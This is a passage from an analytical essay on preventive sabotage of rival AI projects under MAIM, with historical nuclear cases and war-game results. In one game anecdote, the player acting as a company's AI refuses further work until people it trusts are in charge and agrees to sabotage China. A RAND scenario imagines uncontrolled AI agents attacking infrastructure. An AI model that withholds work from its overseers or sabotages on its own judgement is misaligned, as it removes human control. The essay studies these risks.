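3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Armed attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

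Hendrycks and colleagues think armed attacks would probably be unnecessary. Their example of an escalation ladder puts the theft of model weights on the same level as covert sabotage. A lagging state might well prefer theft, though, because it would gain a model, whereas sabotage would only deprive someone else of one.

The paper claims that MAIM is already the default. States wouldn't need a treaty for it to work, only a shared understanding of how vulnerable their projects are. Large data centres are hard to protect from missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still sabotage it. A government that sought dominance would therefore have to expect some rival to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a stalemate that postpones superintelligence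 and gives states time to agree on something better.

They also think that states must work to maintain this default. They say states should make clear how they would respond to particular acts, build data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from rogue actors and let rivals check that their projects are harmless. So they both predict that rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance and recommend that states organise their relations around that threat. The recommendation could be unwise even if the prediction is correct.

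The prediction is currently hard to test. If nobody sabotages a leading AI project, supporters of MAIM can say no project has come close enough to dominance to provoke an attack, and sceptics can say the threat was never real.

### Whether a rival would notice in time

A state has to know about a bid for dominance before it can stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an intelligence recursion as the red line, the threshold that would trigger sabotage. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, before a rival could react.

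Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If it were faster, inspections could help states enforce an earlier red line. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't defined "sufficiently", yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

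This is weak support for a vague red line, because rivals may have spared the grid for other reasons. A blackout is also much easier to recognise than a change in how a company does research. According to Rendall and colleagues, AI coding agents are already so important to AI engineering that the early stages of an intelligence explosion have arguably begun. A company could move gradually from research that AI assists to research that AI runs, and a foreign government might be unable to identify the day the company crossed the line.

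Hendrycks and Khoja mostly agree with their critics about the general problem of visibility. They accept that poor information makes conflict more likely but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a reasonable defence of their recommendation, but poor information could still lead a rival to attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence.

Abecassis also doubts that governments have enough foresight to consider aggressive measures in time, as does Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Oscar Delaney. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and military cyber units prepare attacks even when little is at stake, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert to AI as American ones. This is convincing about spying and preparation, but political leaders would have to order an attack,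 and they may not share their analysts' views.

### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney also question whether either superpower could gain a decisive advantage, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. This disagreement is about the size of the power shift, p₂ − p₁ in the worked example. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, a lagging state has much less to gain from sabotage.

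Their other objection is that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear power can usually tell who has attacked it and be confident of striking back, but a state that suffers sabotage might be unable to do either. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this misunderstands the proposal. Nuclear deterrence relies on threatening to punish an attack after it happens, whereas MAIM relies on threatening to stop a project before it succeeds, and a project can fail without anybody knowing who sabotaged it.

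That answers the objection with respect to the direct effect of sabotage. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use sabotage as a message, with each step showing greater concern and a willingness to go further. A covert operation can't send that message if the victim mistakes it for a software fault or blames the wrong country. An open attack can send it but is much more likely to provoke retaliation.

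Losing a project may also be a weak punishment. In a commentary on MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that a government which halts its own project loses essentially as much as one whose project a rival destroys. If so, the government may as well try. Suppose, again for illustration, that success is worth 1, the project costs 0.2 and rivals have a 60% chance of stopping it. Going ahead is then worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is better than giving up. In this example, the threat works only if rivals have a better than 80% chance of stopping the project or can add some further penalty.

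Abecassis makes a similar argument. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a government determined to continue. Such a government would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research, and it might choose less alarming methods to avoid the most severe responses. If it refused all talks and protected its project anyway, other states would have good evidence of its intentions and could consider stronger measures. This is a plausible account of how sabotage could slow a project, but its explanation of why a determined government would give up relies on the threat of something worse than sabotage.

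The evidence on whether sabotage would succeed is mixed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most AI laboratories is "remarkably lax" and that powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, note that states have found it difficult to severely damage a chosen target by cyberattack. Even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, few such attacks have had a large effect. That record is a reason not to assume that a lagging state could stop a leading project at will, though it may be a poor guide to attacks on AI projects, since a training run is a different kind of target from a country at war.

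Even successful sabotage would probably only delay progress. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, and developers might eventually be able to go beyond the present frontier without enormous data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to slow progress for a while but not stop it permanently. A lagging state might still want the delay, especially if it was close to catching up.

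### Escalation and the nuclear comparison

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn that a state with poor intelligence could attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They admit that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave provocation, but expect this to change as governments understand the technology. Mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff MAIM is named after, would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

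Whether an attack counts as self-defence makes little difference to the company attacked, but it could affect whether the two governments escalate. Both may feel entitled to if the attacker thinks it is defending itself and the other government thinks it has done nothing wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A government that sees AI as an ordinary industry won't expect anyone to attack its data centres, so the threat won't restrain it, and it may take the first attack for the start of a war.

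Hendrycks and Khoja say that they use the nuclear comparison mainly to explain MAIM and don't rest their argument on it. They add that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though reality has often strained its assumptions. They want MAIM only to prevent a conflict for some years, until states can arrange something more stable. These points make the comparison less important, but they also leave MAIM without the decades of experience that make people trust nuclear deterrence.

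Some critics prefer to reduce the reasons for attacking. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States focus on getting through the transition to AGI without a strategic disaster, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. Under their strategy, it would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

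In the worked example, resilience reduces the incentive to attack in two ways. An attacker gains less from hitting a project that can recover quickly. And a country that can defend itself against a rival's AI has less to fear if the rival gets ahead, so it has less reason to attack. The second effect depends on both sides being resilient, but Frelinger and Mueller's advice is for the United States. Following it might make an American attack on a Chinese project less likely without doing much to reassure Beijing.

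### What happens when a project is hard to sabotage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise perhaps the most serious difficulty for MAIM. A leading AI project might become very secure, partly because it could use its own AI systems to find and fix security flaws. If rivals could no longer get in by cyberattack or other covert means, they would have only missiles left to threaten it with. They might also be wrong about where to aim, particularly if the project had begun to hide its most advanced work. A government might then fire at a data centre that was training nothing dangerous, and risk a nuclear war.

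Hendrycks and Khoja don't address this paper, but their essay contains a partial answer. Protecting a project against every available form of attack would take enough time and money to make the project less competitive. Under MAIM, states should also avoid fortifying their projects in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation. If a state did so anyway, its rivals would have a warning.

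This answer works best in the near term. As AI becomes better at finding and repairing software faults, protection might become much cheaper, and a developer could improve it without large or visible changes to its buildings. Developers also need to keep criminals and terrorists away from their models, whether or not they seek dominance, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend stronger security for that purpose. A foreign government would have trouble telling whether an American company had improved its defences to stop thieves or to protect a bid for superintelligence.

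Better security could also push some states towards war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. Stealing models lets a state keep up without fighting. Most Western developers would presumably still want to stop the theft, but if they succeeded, the state might have to either accept its decline or do something much more dangerous.

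Longer delays would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI, but states trying to deter each other might train their AI systems to prevail over a powerful enemy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that such systems would be more inclined to seek power. They are unsure whether deterrence or an open race would carry the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They think deterrence is worth studying but don't endorse it in general.

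### How likely a preventive attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the political conditions that would make states more likely to attack and applied them to three scenarios. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

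A state that already has AGI may be more dangerous than one that is behind. One possible reason is that it knows what the technology can do and may already have new means of attack, while a lagging state has to act on a forecast. By this reasoning, if an American company had the world's only AGI, an American attack on a Chinese project that was about to catch up would be more likely than a Chinese attack on the company. Western developers would be in greater danger if a Chinese project reached AGI first and Beijing wanted to keep its monopoly. These are judgements about incentives, since no state has yet had an AGI monopoly.

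The risk of an attack depends greatly on what leaders believe about AI. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary of a version of the study called *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, AI would make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". This creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because leaders who understand how far AI could change the world may prepare for it better but may also see more reason to attack.

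For now, Rendall and colleagues expect disbelief to reduce the risk. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The same complacency could lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme.

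But clear evidence that a rival's leading AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion might lead a government to accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The danger of an attack could therefore stay low for years and then rise very quickly. A government that was convinced late would also think it had little time to act, which would make careful decisions harder.

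A conflict could also begin without either government having planned to attack an AI company. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and an AI race would add to the existing tension over the island. Rendall and colleagues also warn that one side might enter a confrontation unaware that the other had already compromised its systems, so that both expected to win.

There is little direct evidence for most of these arguments. The closest evidence is the history of attacks on nuclear programmes, and war games can show how people behave when they have to make such decisions. Still, the arguments give reason to think that a lagging state's choice of method would depend on its circumstances. Espionage is attractive even to a government that expects little from AI. Covert sabotage requires a reasonable chance of success and some belief that the rival's lead will matter. An armed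 attack on a nuclear power makes sense only to leaders who are convinced that they are about to lose something irreplaceable and have no safer way to prevent it.

### What this means for the companies

Preventive sabotage would mostly target companies, at least while private firms build the leading systems. But deterrence is a relationship between governments. A company can't retaliate against a foreign state or negotiate a red line with it, so it would have to rely on its own government to do both. If that government chose not to respond to an attack, perhaps to avoid a wider conflict, the company would bear the loss.

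A company could also be attacked even if it didn't want to dominate anyone, because a rival government would act on its own beliefs about what the company was close to building and who would control the result. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei's statement that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage" once AI helps to make smarter AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on doing ten years of research in a year or even a month. Such statements may impress investors and recruits, but a foreign intelligence analyst might read them as plans to cross the line that states should defend under MAIM.

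A company would not necessarily be safer if it said less about its work, because rivals might assume the worst and would have a stronger reason to spy on it. Showing them that a project was harmless could reduce the danger, but the company would have to give outsiders some access without exposing its trade secrets or making future break-ins easier.

Companies have some control over how much damage an attack would cause. If the same data centre trains a company's most advanced model and runs its services for hospitals and banks, an attack on the training will also disrupt those services. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services so that they can leave the services alone. Companies could make this easier by keeping the two in separate data centres, though that would also make the dangerous projects easier to find.

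Companies are more likely to face lower levels of hostility, such as spying, first. Spies would want to know how close a project was to a recursion long before any government considered stopping it. A company that found an intruder in its network might not be able to tell whether the intruder was there to copy its model, judge whether the project was a threat, or prepare to disable it.

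## What historical cases show about attacks on a rival's technology

What states did while a rival was still building its first bomb is a more useful guide to preventive sabotage than the nuclear standoff that gave MAIM its name. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) gathers the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and tests which circumstances made this more likely. It counts only the use of force to delay a bomb, so its data can't show how often states spy on a rival instead of bombing it.

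### What makes an attack more likely

States have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Most of these attacks came during existing wars. For example, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, written in January 2012, counts only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

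Fuhrmann also describes several cases in which a state seriously considered striking another's programme but held back. In the 1980s, for instance, Indira Gandhi approved a plan to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India dropped it at the last minute.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policies diverged. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation, but not the judgements about what counts as seriously considering an attack.

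The United States and China fought each other in Korea, their foreign policies diverge, and only China is autocratic. On these three measures, an American attack on a Chinese project fits the historical pattern better than the reverse. But the finding about autocracies reflects a fear that autocrats will use the bomb recklessly, and China's leaders might not find a democracy any more reassuring. Egypt and Libya both considered attacking Israel's main nuclear facility, and Pakistan considered attacking India's, even though Israel and India were democracies.

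The attackers have often been democracies, including the United States, Britain and Israel. This counts against the idea that democracies would behave noticeably better than autocracies with the same abilities and fears. It isn't conclusive, since these countries also had better air forces than most autocracies.

Surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. But there were so few attacks that their study could easily have missed a real effect. Fuhrmann himself gives examples of governments that held back because they feared the consequences. George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", although he thought the mission would be easy.

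A second statistical study supports the commitment-problem explanation more directly. Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that a weapons programme gives rivals a reason to settle their grievances before it is complete, by force if necessary. Their comparison of programmes and armed disputes across countries is consistent with this argument.

### Six cases compared

The statistics say little about why governments choose one method over another. The following cases differ in method and outcome.

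| Case | Balance of power | Retaliation to expect | Means | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and the Manhattan Project, 1941–45 | Wartime allies; the United States was richer and ahead | Arrests and lost trust | Spies among the staff | No damage; faster Soviet progress |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | The United States was far stronger; China had no bomb | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases | Air strikes and commando raids, only planned | None; China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
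| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Israel had an undeclared arsenal; Iraq was fighting Iran | Limited | Air raid | Loss of the reactor; length of delay in dispute |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Israel was much stronger | Limited | Air raid | Loss of the reactor |
| Stuxnet and Iran, about 2007–10 | The likely attackers were much stronger | Cyberattacks, or violence by allied groups | Malware | Loss of about 1,000 centrifuges |
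| Israel, the United States and Iran, June 2025 | The attackers were much stronger | Missiles | Air strikes | Heavy damage, but a stock of uranium survived |

Several people working on the Manhattan Project passed secrets to Moscow. The most important was probably Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who described the design of the plutonium bomb in detail. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of that design, and historians usually estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Spies with such access could at least have tried to damage equipment or mislead their colleagues, but there is no good evidence that Moscow asked them to.

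Soviet spies may have stolen secrets from the American bomb project rather than sabotaging it because theft was more useful. A spy who sabotaged the work would probably have lost his access, and the Soviet Union would have gained no bomb. But the Soviet Union and the United States were also allies, and the American bomb was originally meant for use against Germany. In the same years, the Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for German nuclear research. They sent commandos in 1942, bombed the plant in 1943 and sank a ferry carrying its equipment in 1944. The technology was much the same in both cases, but the Allies were at war with Germany and had no reason to preserve its programme.

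### Why the United States did not attack China

The American deliberations over China's nuclear program come closest to the situation that MAIM describes, because a nuclear-armed leader was considering whether to stop a weaker rival from catching up. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the deliberations from declassified documents. President Kennedy wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. His security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed such discussions as just talk, but the documents show that officials had drawn up plans for an air attack and studied raids by Taiwanese commandos. Governments today could be secretly making similar plans against rival AI projects.

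Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main case against an attack. He argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could still destroy China and China could not do the same. In the worked example of preventive war, this corresponds to a small expected shift in power. In 1964 he added that an attack would delay China's program by only four or five years, that American intelligence might not have found all the targets, and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

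The United States also wanted Soviet help, or at least Soviet consent. Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest when an American envoy raised the matter in July 1963, and the Soviet ambassador was equally unreceptive in September 1964. By then President Lyndon Johnson had approved his advisers' recommendation not to make an unprovoked attack. He was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace.

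An attack might well have hit the wrong place. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, one of the sites that commandos might have raided. Instead, it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that Robert Johnson had thought unfinished.

After the test, the Johnson administration kept watching the programme and used trade controls to deny it advanced products. The closest modern equivalent is the American limit on chip sales to China. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good, since China did not become more aggressive once it had the bomb. Kennedy had been much more afraid, and a leader who shared his fears might have decided differently on the same evidence.

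### What strikes and sabotage achieved

In 1981, Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in a raid that killed eleven people. The raid also led France, which had supplied the reactor, to stop helping Iraq's nuclear programme. But in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. After the raid, Iraq pursued a bomb with more determination.

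Osiraq was officially a civilian reactor, and international inspectors had access to it. Israel attacked anyway because it did not trust Saddam Hussein's intentions. A government that already sees an AI company as part of an enemy's power might likewise not believe the company when it describes its work as commercial.

The Stuxnet computer worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at destructive speeds while operators saw normal readings. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. Estimates of how long the attack delayed Iran's nuclear program range from almost no time to about two years. The worm also spread to computers far outside Iran, and security researchers discovered it in 2010.

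Stuxnet shows that a state can sabotage a closely guarded project from a distance. It probably let the attackers delay a more dangerous decision about air strikes. Corrupted software that made training runs slightly worse would be a similar threat to an AI developer, since engineers might spend months looking for an innocent explanation.

The delay didn't resolve the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and began a second campaign in February 2026, after three rounds of inconclusive talks, according to CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program*. Fuhrmann and Kreps had considered an attack less likely than the media suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. Their prediction was wrong, but the two countries exchanged direct fire twice in 2024, so the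 2025 attack still fits their theory.

Iran hoped that being close to a nuclear bomb would help protect it. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) argues that this strategy risked provoking the attack Iran wanted to avoid, and that the strikes on Iran proved it had failed. A country that is nearly able to build a dangerous technology can therefore be in more danger than one that is far behind or has already built it. The same could be true of an AI developer that announces it is close to superintelligence but can't yet use it to defend itself.

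The 2025 strikes on Iran also show that a bombing campaign can miss important material. War on the Rocks reports that Iran's last verified stock included 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for up to ten bombs after further enrichment. This uranium was in tunnels that the strikes left structurally intact. *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran* (Eisenstadt 2025) mentions the worry that the strikes could strengthen Iranians who want a bomb, although they could also strengthen those who oppose building one.

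### When companies were the target

In January 2010, Google disclosed that intruders operating from China had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. At least twenty other large companies had suffered similar attacks. Google believed that a main aim was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. The Washington Post reported in 2013, citing American officials, that the intruders had also gained access to records of American surveillance orders. Those records could have shown Beijing which of its agents were under suspicion. China denied any involvement.

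If these accounts are right, the attackers valued Google mainly for the information it held about other people. Many users now tell AI systems about their work and private lives, so an AI developer could be a target for the same reason, even if its models were no better than China's own. Google responded to the attack by ending its censorship of search results in China and moving the service to Hong Kong, and it lost most of its Chinese search business as a result.

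In 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking several American organisations, including Westinghouse, which was building nuclear power plants in China with a state-owned partner. The indictment alleges that one officer stole the company's pipe designs in 2010. China rejected the charges, and the case never came to trial. If the allegations are true, the partnership did not protect Westinghouse from theft, though China had good reason to keep the company in business.

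A government's actions can also provoke attacks on companies. In 2012, malware wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Around the same time, hackers repeatedly overloaded the websites of American banks. American officials blamed Iran for both, though Iran denied responsibility. Many analysts saw the attacks partly as a response to Stuxnet, which governments had carried out. If they were right, American sabotage of a Chinese AI project could likewise lead to reprisals against American developers that had nothing to do with it.

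### Sharing safety knowledge with an enemy

Rivals have occasionally helped each other avoid accidents. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone without the right code from arming a weapon. American officials described the general idea publicly, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt similar controls. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, so the United States gained from making its enemy's weapons safer. In 1971, the two governments agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might start a nuclear war.

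This cooperation was narrow because, although describing the principle of a lock revealed little, detailed designs could have shown how American weapons worked or how to bypass their controls. AI developers would face a similar problem if they shared a safety method that also made models more capable. Still, the Cold War example shows that even states with thousands of warheads aimed at each other can cooperate on some parts of a technology.

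### How well the pattern holds

These cases suggest that theft is common, sabotage is rarer, and open attacks mostly hit states that can't retaliate in kind. The record is biased toward open attacks, though, because a bombed reactor is hard to hide while espionage can stay secret for decades. Theodore Hall, another Manhattan Project physicist, became publicly known as a Soviet spy only in the 1990s. The missing cases are more likely to be thefts than air raids, so theft is probably even more common than the record suggests. Sabotage might also be less rare than it seems, because some of it may have been mistaken for equipment failure.

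All of Israel's and America's open peacetime strikes on nuclear programs hit countries without nuclear weapons, but this is almost true by definition, because the purpose was to stop those countries from getting them. Lacking nuclear weapons also wasn't enough to bring on an attack, since the United States decided not to strike China in 1963, before China had a bomb.

States that already have nuclear weapons are therefore a better test. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities but did not. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona facility in 1991, but only during a war, and missed. In June 2025, an Iranian missile damaged laboratories at Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science, again after fighting had begun. No state is known to have openly bombed the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime.

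An armed Chinese attack on an American data centre would therefore be unprecedented unless the two countries were already at war. If they were, AI companies would have much less reason to feel safe, based on past cases. Even scientists could be at risk, since Israel deliberately killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025.

### Where AI differs from nuclear technology

The Soviet Union had the design of the American plutonium bomb by 1945 but took four more years to test its own, mainly because it had to produce the plutonium. Stolen model weights would be useful much sooner to a state that already had enough advanced chips, so theft is more attractive for AI than it was for the bomb. Sabotaging weights may be less effective, because a developer can keep copies in several places. Chips and power stations are harder to replace, so an attacker who wanted a long delay would have more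 reason to target them.

Private ownership also makes the nuclear comparison less reliable. The American army ran the Manhattan Project, so an attack on it would plainly have been an attack on the United States. A rival might expect a weaker response if it attacked a company, especially if it did so covertly. A company might also be easier to infiltrate, since AI developers hire internationally and sell access to their systems to millions of customers.

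The small number of cases is another reason for caution. Israel took part in all four of the best-known peacetime bombing campaigns against nuclear programmes, in 1981, 2007, 2025 and 2026. Lawfare also notes that military action against such programmes is exceptional and mostly Israeli. Israel is a small country, and some of its leaders saw an enemy bomb as a threat to its existence. Neither China nor the United States is in that position now, though a government that expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might come to see that as a threat to its own existence.

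It may also be harder to tell how close an AI project is to success than a nuclear one. Nuclear programmes have physical signs of progress, such as enriched uranium and test sites, yet governments still misjudge them. On 15 October 1964, after studying photographs of a test tower in western China, CIA scientists predicted a nuclear test within six to eight months. China tested its bomb the next day. In March 2026, the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat* found no evidence for the American claim that Iran's programmes posed an imminent threat.

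## What war games and surveys show

No government has yet faced a rival that seemed about to build superintelligence, so researchers have used games to see what people would do in that position. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a series of reports from RAND, explains that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter in a problem or how they connect. The designer of a formal model has to settle those questions at the start. Players in a game can also do things that its designers never considered.

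### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a board game about an AI race. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it typically has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game lasts four to five hours. In each turn, teams decide what their researchers will work on and which policies to adopt. They can bargain with each other, announce their actions or act in secret. A facilitator judges whether an action could work and may roll dice to decide whether it does.

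In one online game, the team playing Alphabet, Google's parent company, worked on AGI in violation of an American-led agreement and then openly admitted it. The facilitator thought afterwards that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the work secret, because it had better cyber capabilities than the US government in that game, but that dice should have decided whether it succeeded. Since Alphabet is an American company, the game also shows that rival states aren't the only actors that might break such an agreement.

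Three senior facilitators later pooled their experience of 43 games, held over about four years. They found that races tended to be destabilising, and that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Teams often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Cooperation was most likely to succeed when teams recognised the danger early, had time to build trust and could check whether others were keeping their promises. Cybersecurity was often important too, since a team can lose its lead if its research is stolen.

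These findings come from the facilitators' memories, not from consistent scoring of every game, so they can't reliably show how often races ended in conflict. The facilitators had also helped design or run the game for years. If the rules make unrestrained racing dangerous, players will do badly when they race. The results are more informative about behaviour the rules left open, such as how readily teams made agreements and how often those agreements came under strain.

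### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's exercises are shorter and focus on one government. Between 10 and 16 people play senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor. They receive intelligence about a crisis, discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared and recommend a response to the president. A second turn then changes the situation.

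Girven, who works on the project, counts 52 sessions over about a year, which used nine scenarios and took more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now reports hundreds of simulations. The published reports cover only some of these sessions.

The scenario closest to the question of rival state projects is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe its two turns:

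1. American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months.
2. A leading American AI company says that it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the US government for direct support.

Players with different beliefs about AI disagreed about how to respond to China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI endangering humanity recommended countering Chinese progress or speeding up American progress. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

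This modestly supports the theory that preventive attacks depend on how much leaders expect AI to shift the balance of power. All the players had the same scenario and defended the same country, so different views about China's hostility can't have been the only reason they disagreed. But Predd and colleagues describe tendencies in a discussion. They did not randomly give some players more reason than others to believe in a first-mover advantage, and players who already favoured confrontation may have found that belief convenient.

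The players were also deciding what the United States should do about a Chinese project, so the results are evidence about American hostility towards a rival. They don't directly show what Beijing would do to an American company. If Chinese officials reasoned the same way, some would presumably want to counter the company and others would want a deal. No comparable series of games with Chinese officials has been published.

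To help the American company, players often favoured more investment and looser energy regulations, and they discussed giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted a framework for the government to work with the companies as AI became more powerful. Such help could make a developer more capable, but it would give Chinese analysts more reason to treat the company as an arm of the American state.

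Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin on the United States. In the second turn, set about a week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. RAND ran it four times with different players. Smith and colleagues report that players preferred very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they believed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else was behind the attack.

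A government might retaliate against a rival for something an AI did by itself. Suppose an American developer lost control of a model and the model damaged Chinese power stations. Beijing might take this for an American attack and retaliate against the developer or the US government. The exercise doesn't show how likely such a mistake is, because uncertainty about who was responsible was built into the scenario from the first turn. Players saw no good response that would work regardless of who was responsible. They also pointed out that most people with the skills to analyse a rogue AI work for private companies, so the government might need an AI developer's help to avoid blaming the wrong country.

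Another RAND report, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), is about biological threats. It covers ten game sessions with 119 participants, including senior officials, and is one of the larger sets of games on advanced AI. But the scenario isn't about a rival developer, so it provides little evidence on whether officials would attack one.

### The AI Futures Project's games

The AI Futures Project is the nonprofit behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence. Its members held about 25 tabletop exercises while writing the scenario. On its *About Us* page, the organisation invites other groups to run the exercise themselves or have it run for them. There seems to be no published analysis of these sessions comparable to RAND's reports, so most of what is known about the results comes from individual players.

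Their accounts describe quite different outcomes. In one session, the US government took over an American AI company, and the player representing the company's AI refused to do any more work on AI capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, but was still willing to sabotage China's progress.

In another session, the American leadership led an international agreement to pause, but it had started out much more worried about AI than the player who described the session expects real leaders to be. A player in a third game thought that China, which was in a weak position, had been too timid, and wanted to try again and push harder for an early deal. Games are good at revealing overlooked moves like this one. A lagging state may be able to use its capacity to cause trouble as a bargaining chip without attacking anyone.

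These stories are anecdotes, and people are more likely to write about a surprising game than a dull one. They can show that a sequence of events is imaginable, but a reader can't tell how many other sessions went differently.

### How much the organisers decide in advance

Two Moonshots includes a Chinese crash programme in its scenario, so it can't test whether China would start one. The AI Futures games start from the premise that superintelligence may be close, so players will spend more time on desperate measures than they would if they started from the view that AI is an ordinary, slowly spreading technology. Organisers also decide who is ahead and how much each side can see.

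The odds that facilitators assign to actions can matter just as much. Suppose a team tries to sabotage its rival once a turn for five turns. If the facilitator gives each attempt a 10% chance of success, at least one will succeed in 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of games. At 30%, this rises to 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%. Experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could seriously damage an AI project, so a facilitator could defend either number. A report that sabotage worked in most games might therefore reflect little more than the facilitator's opinion.

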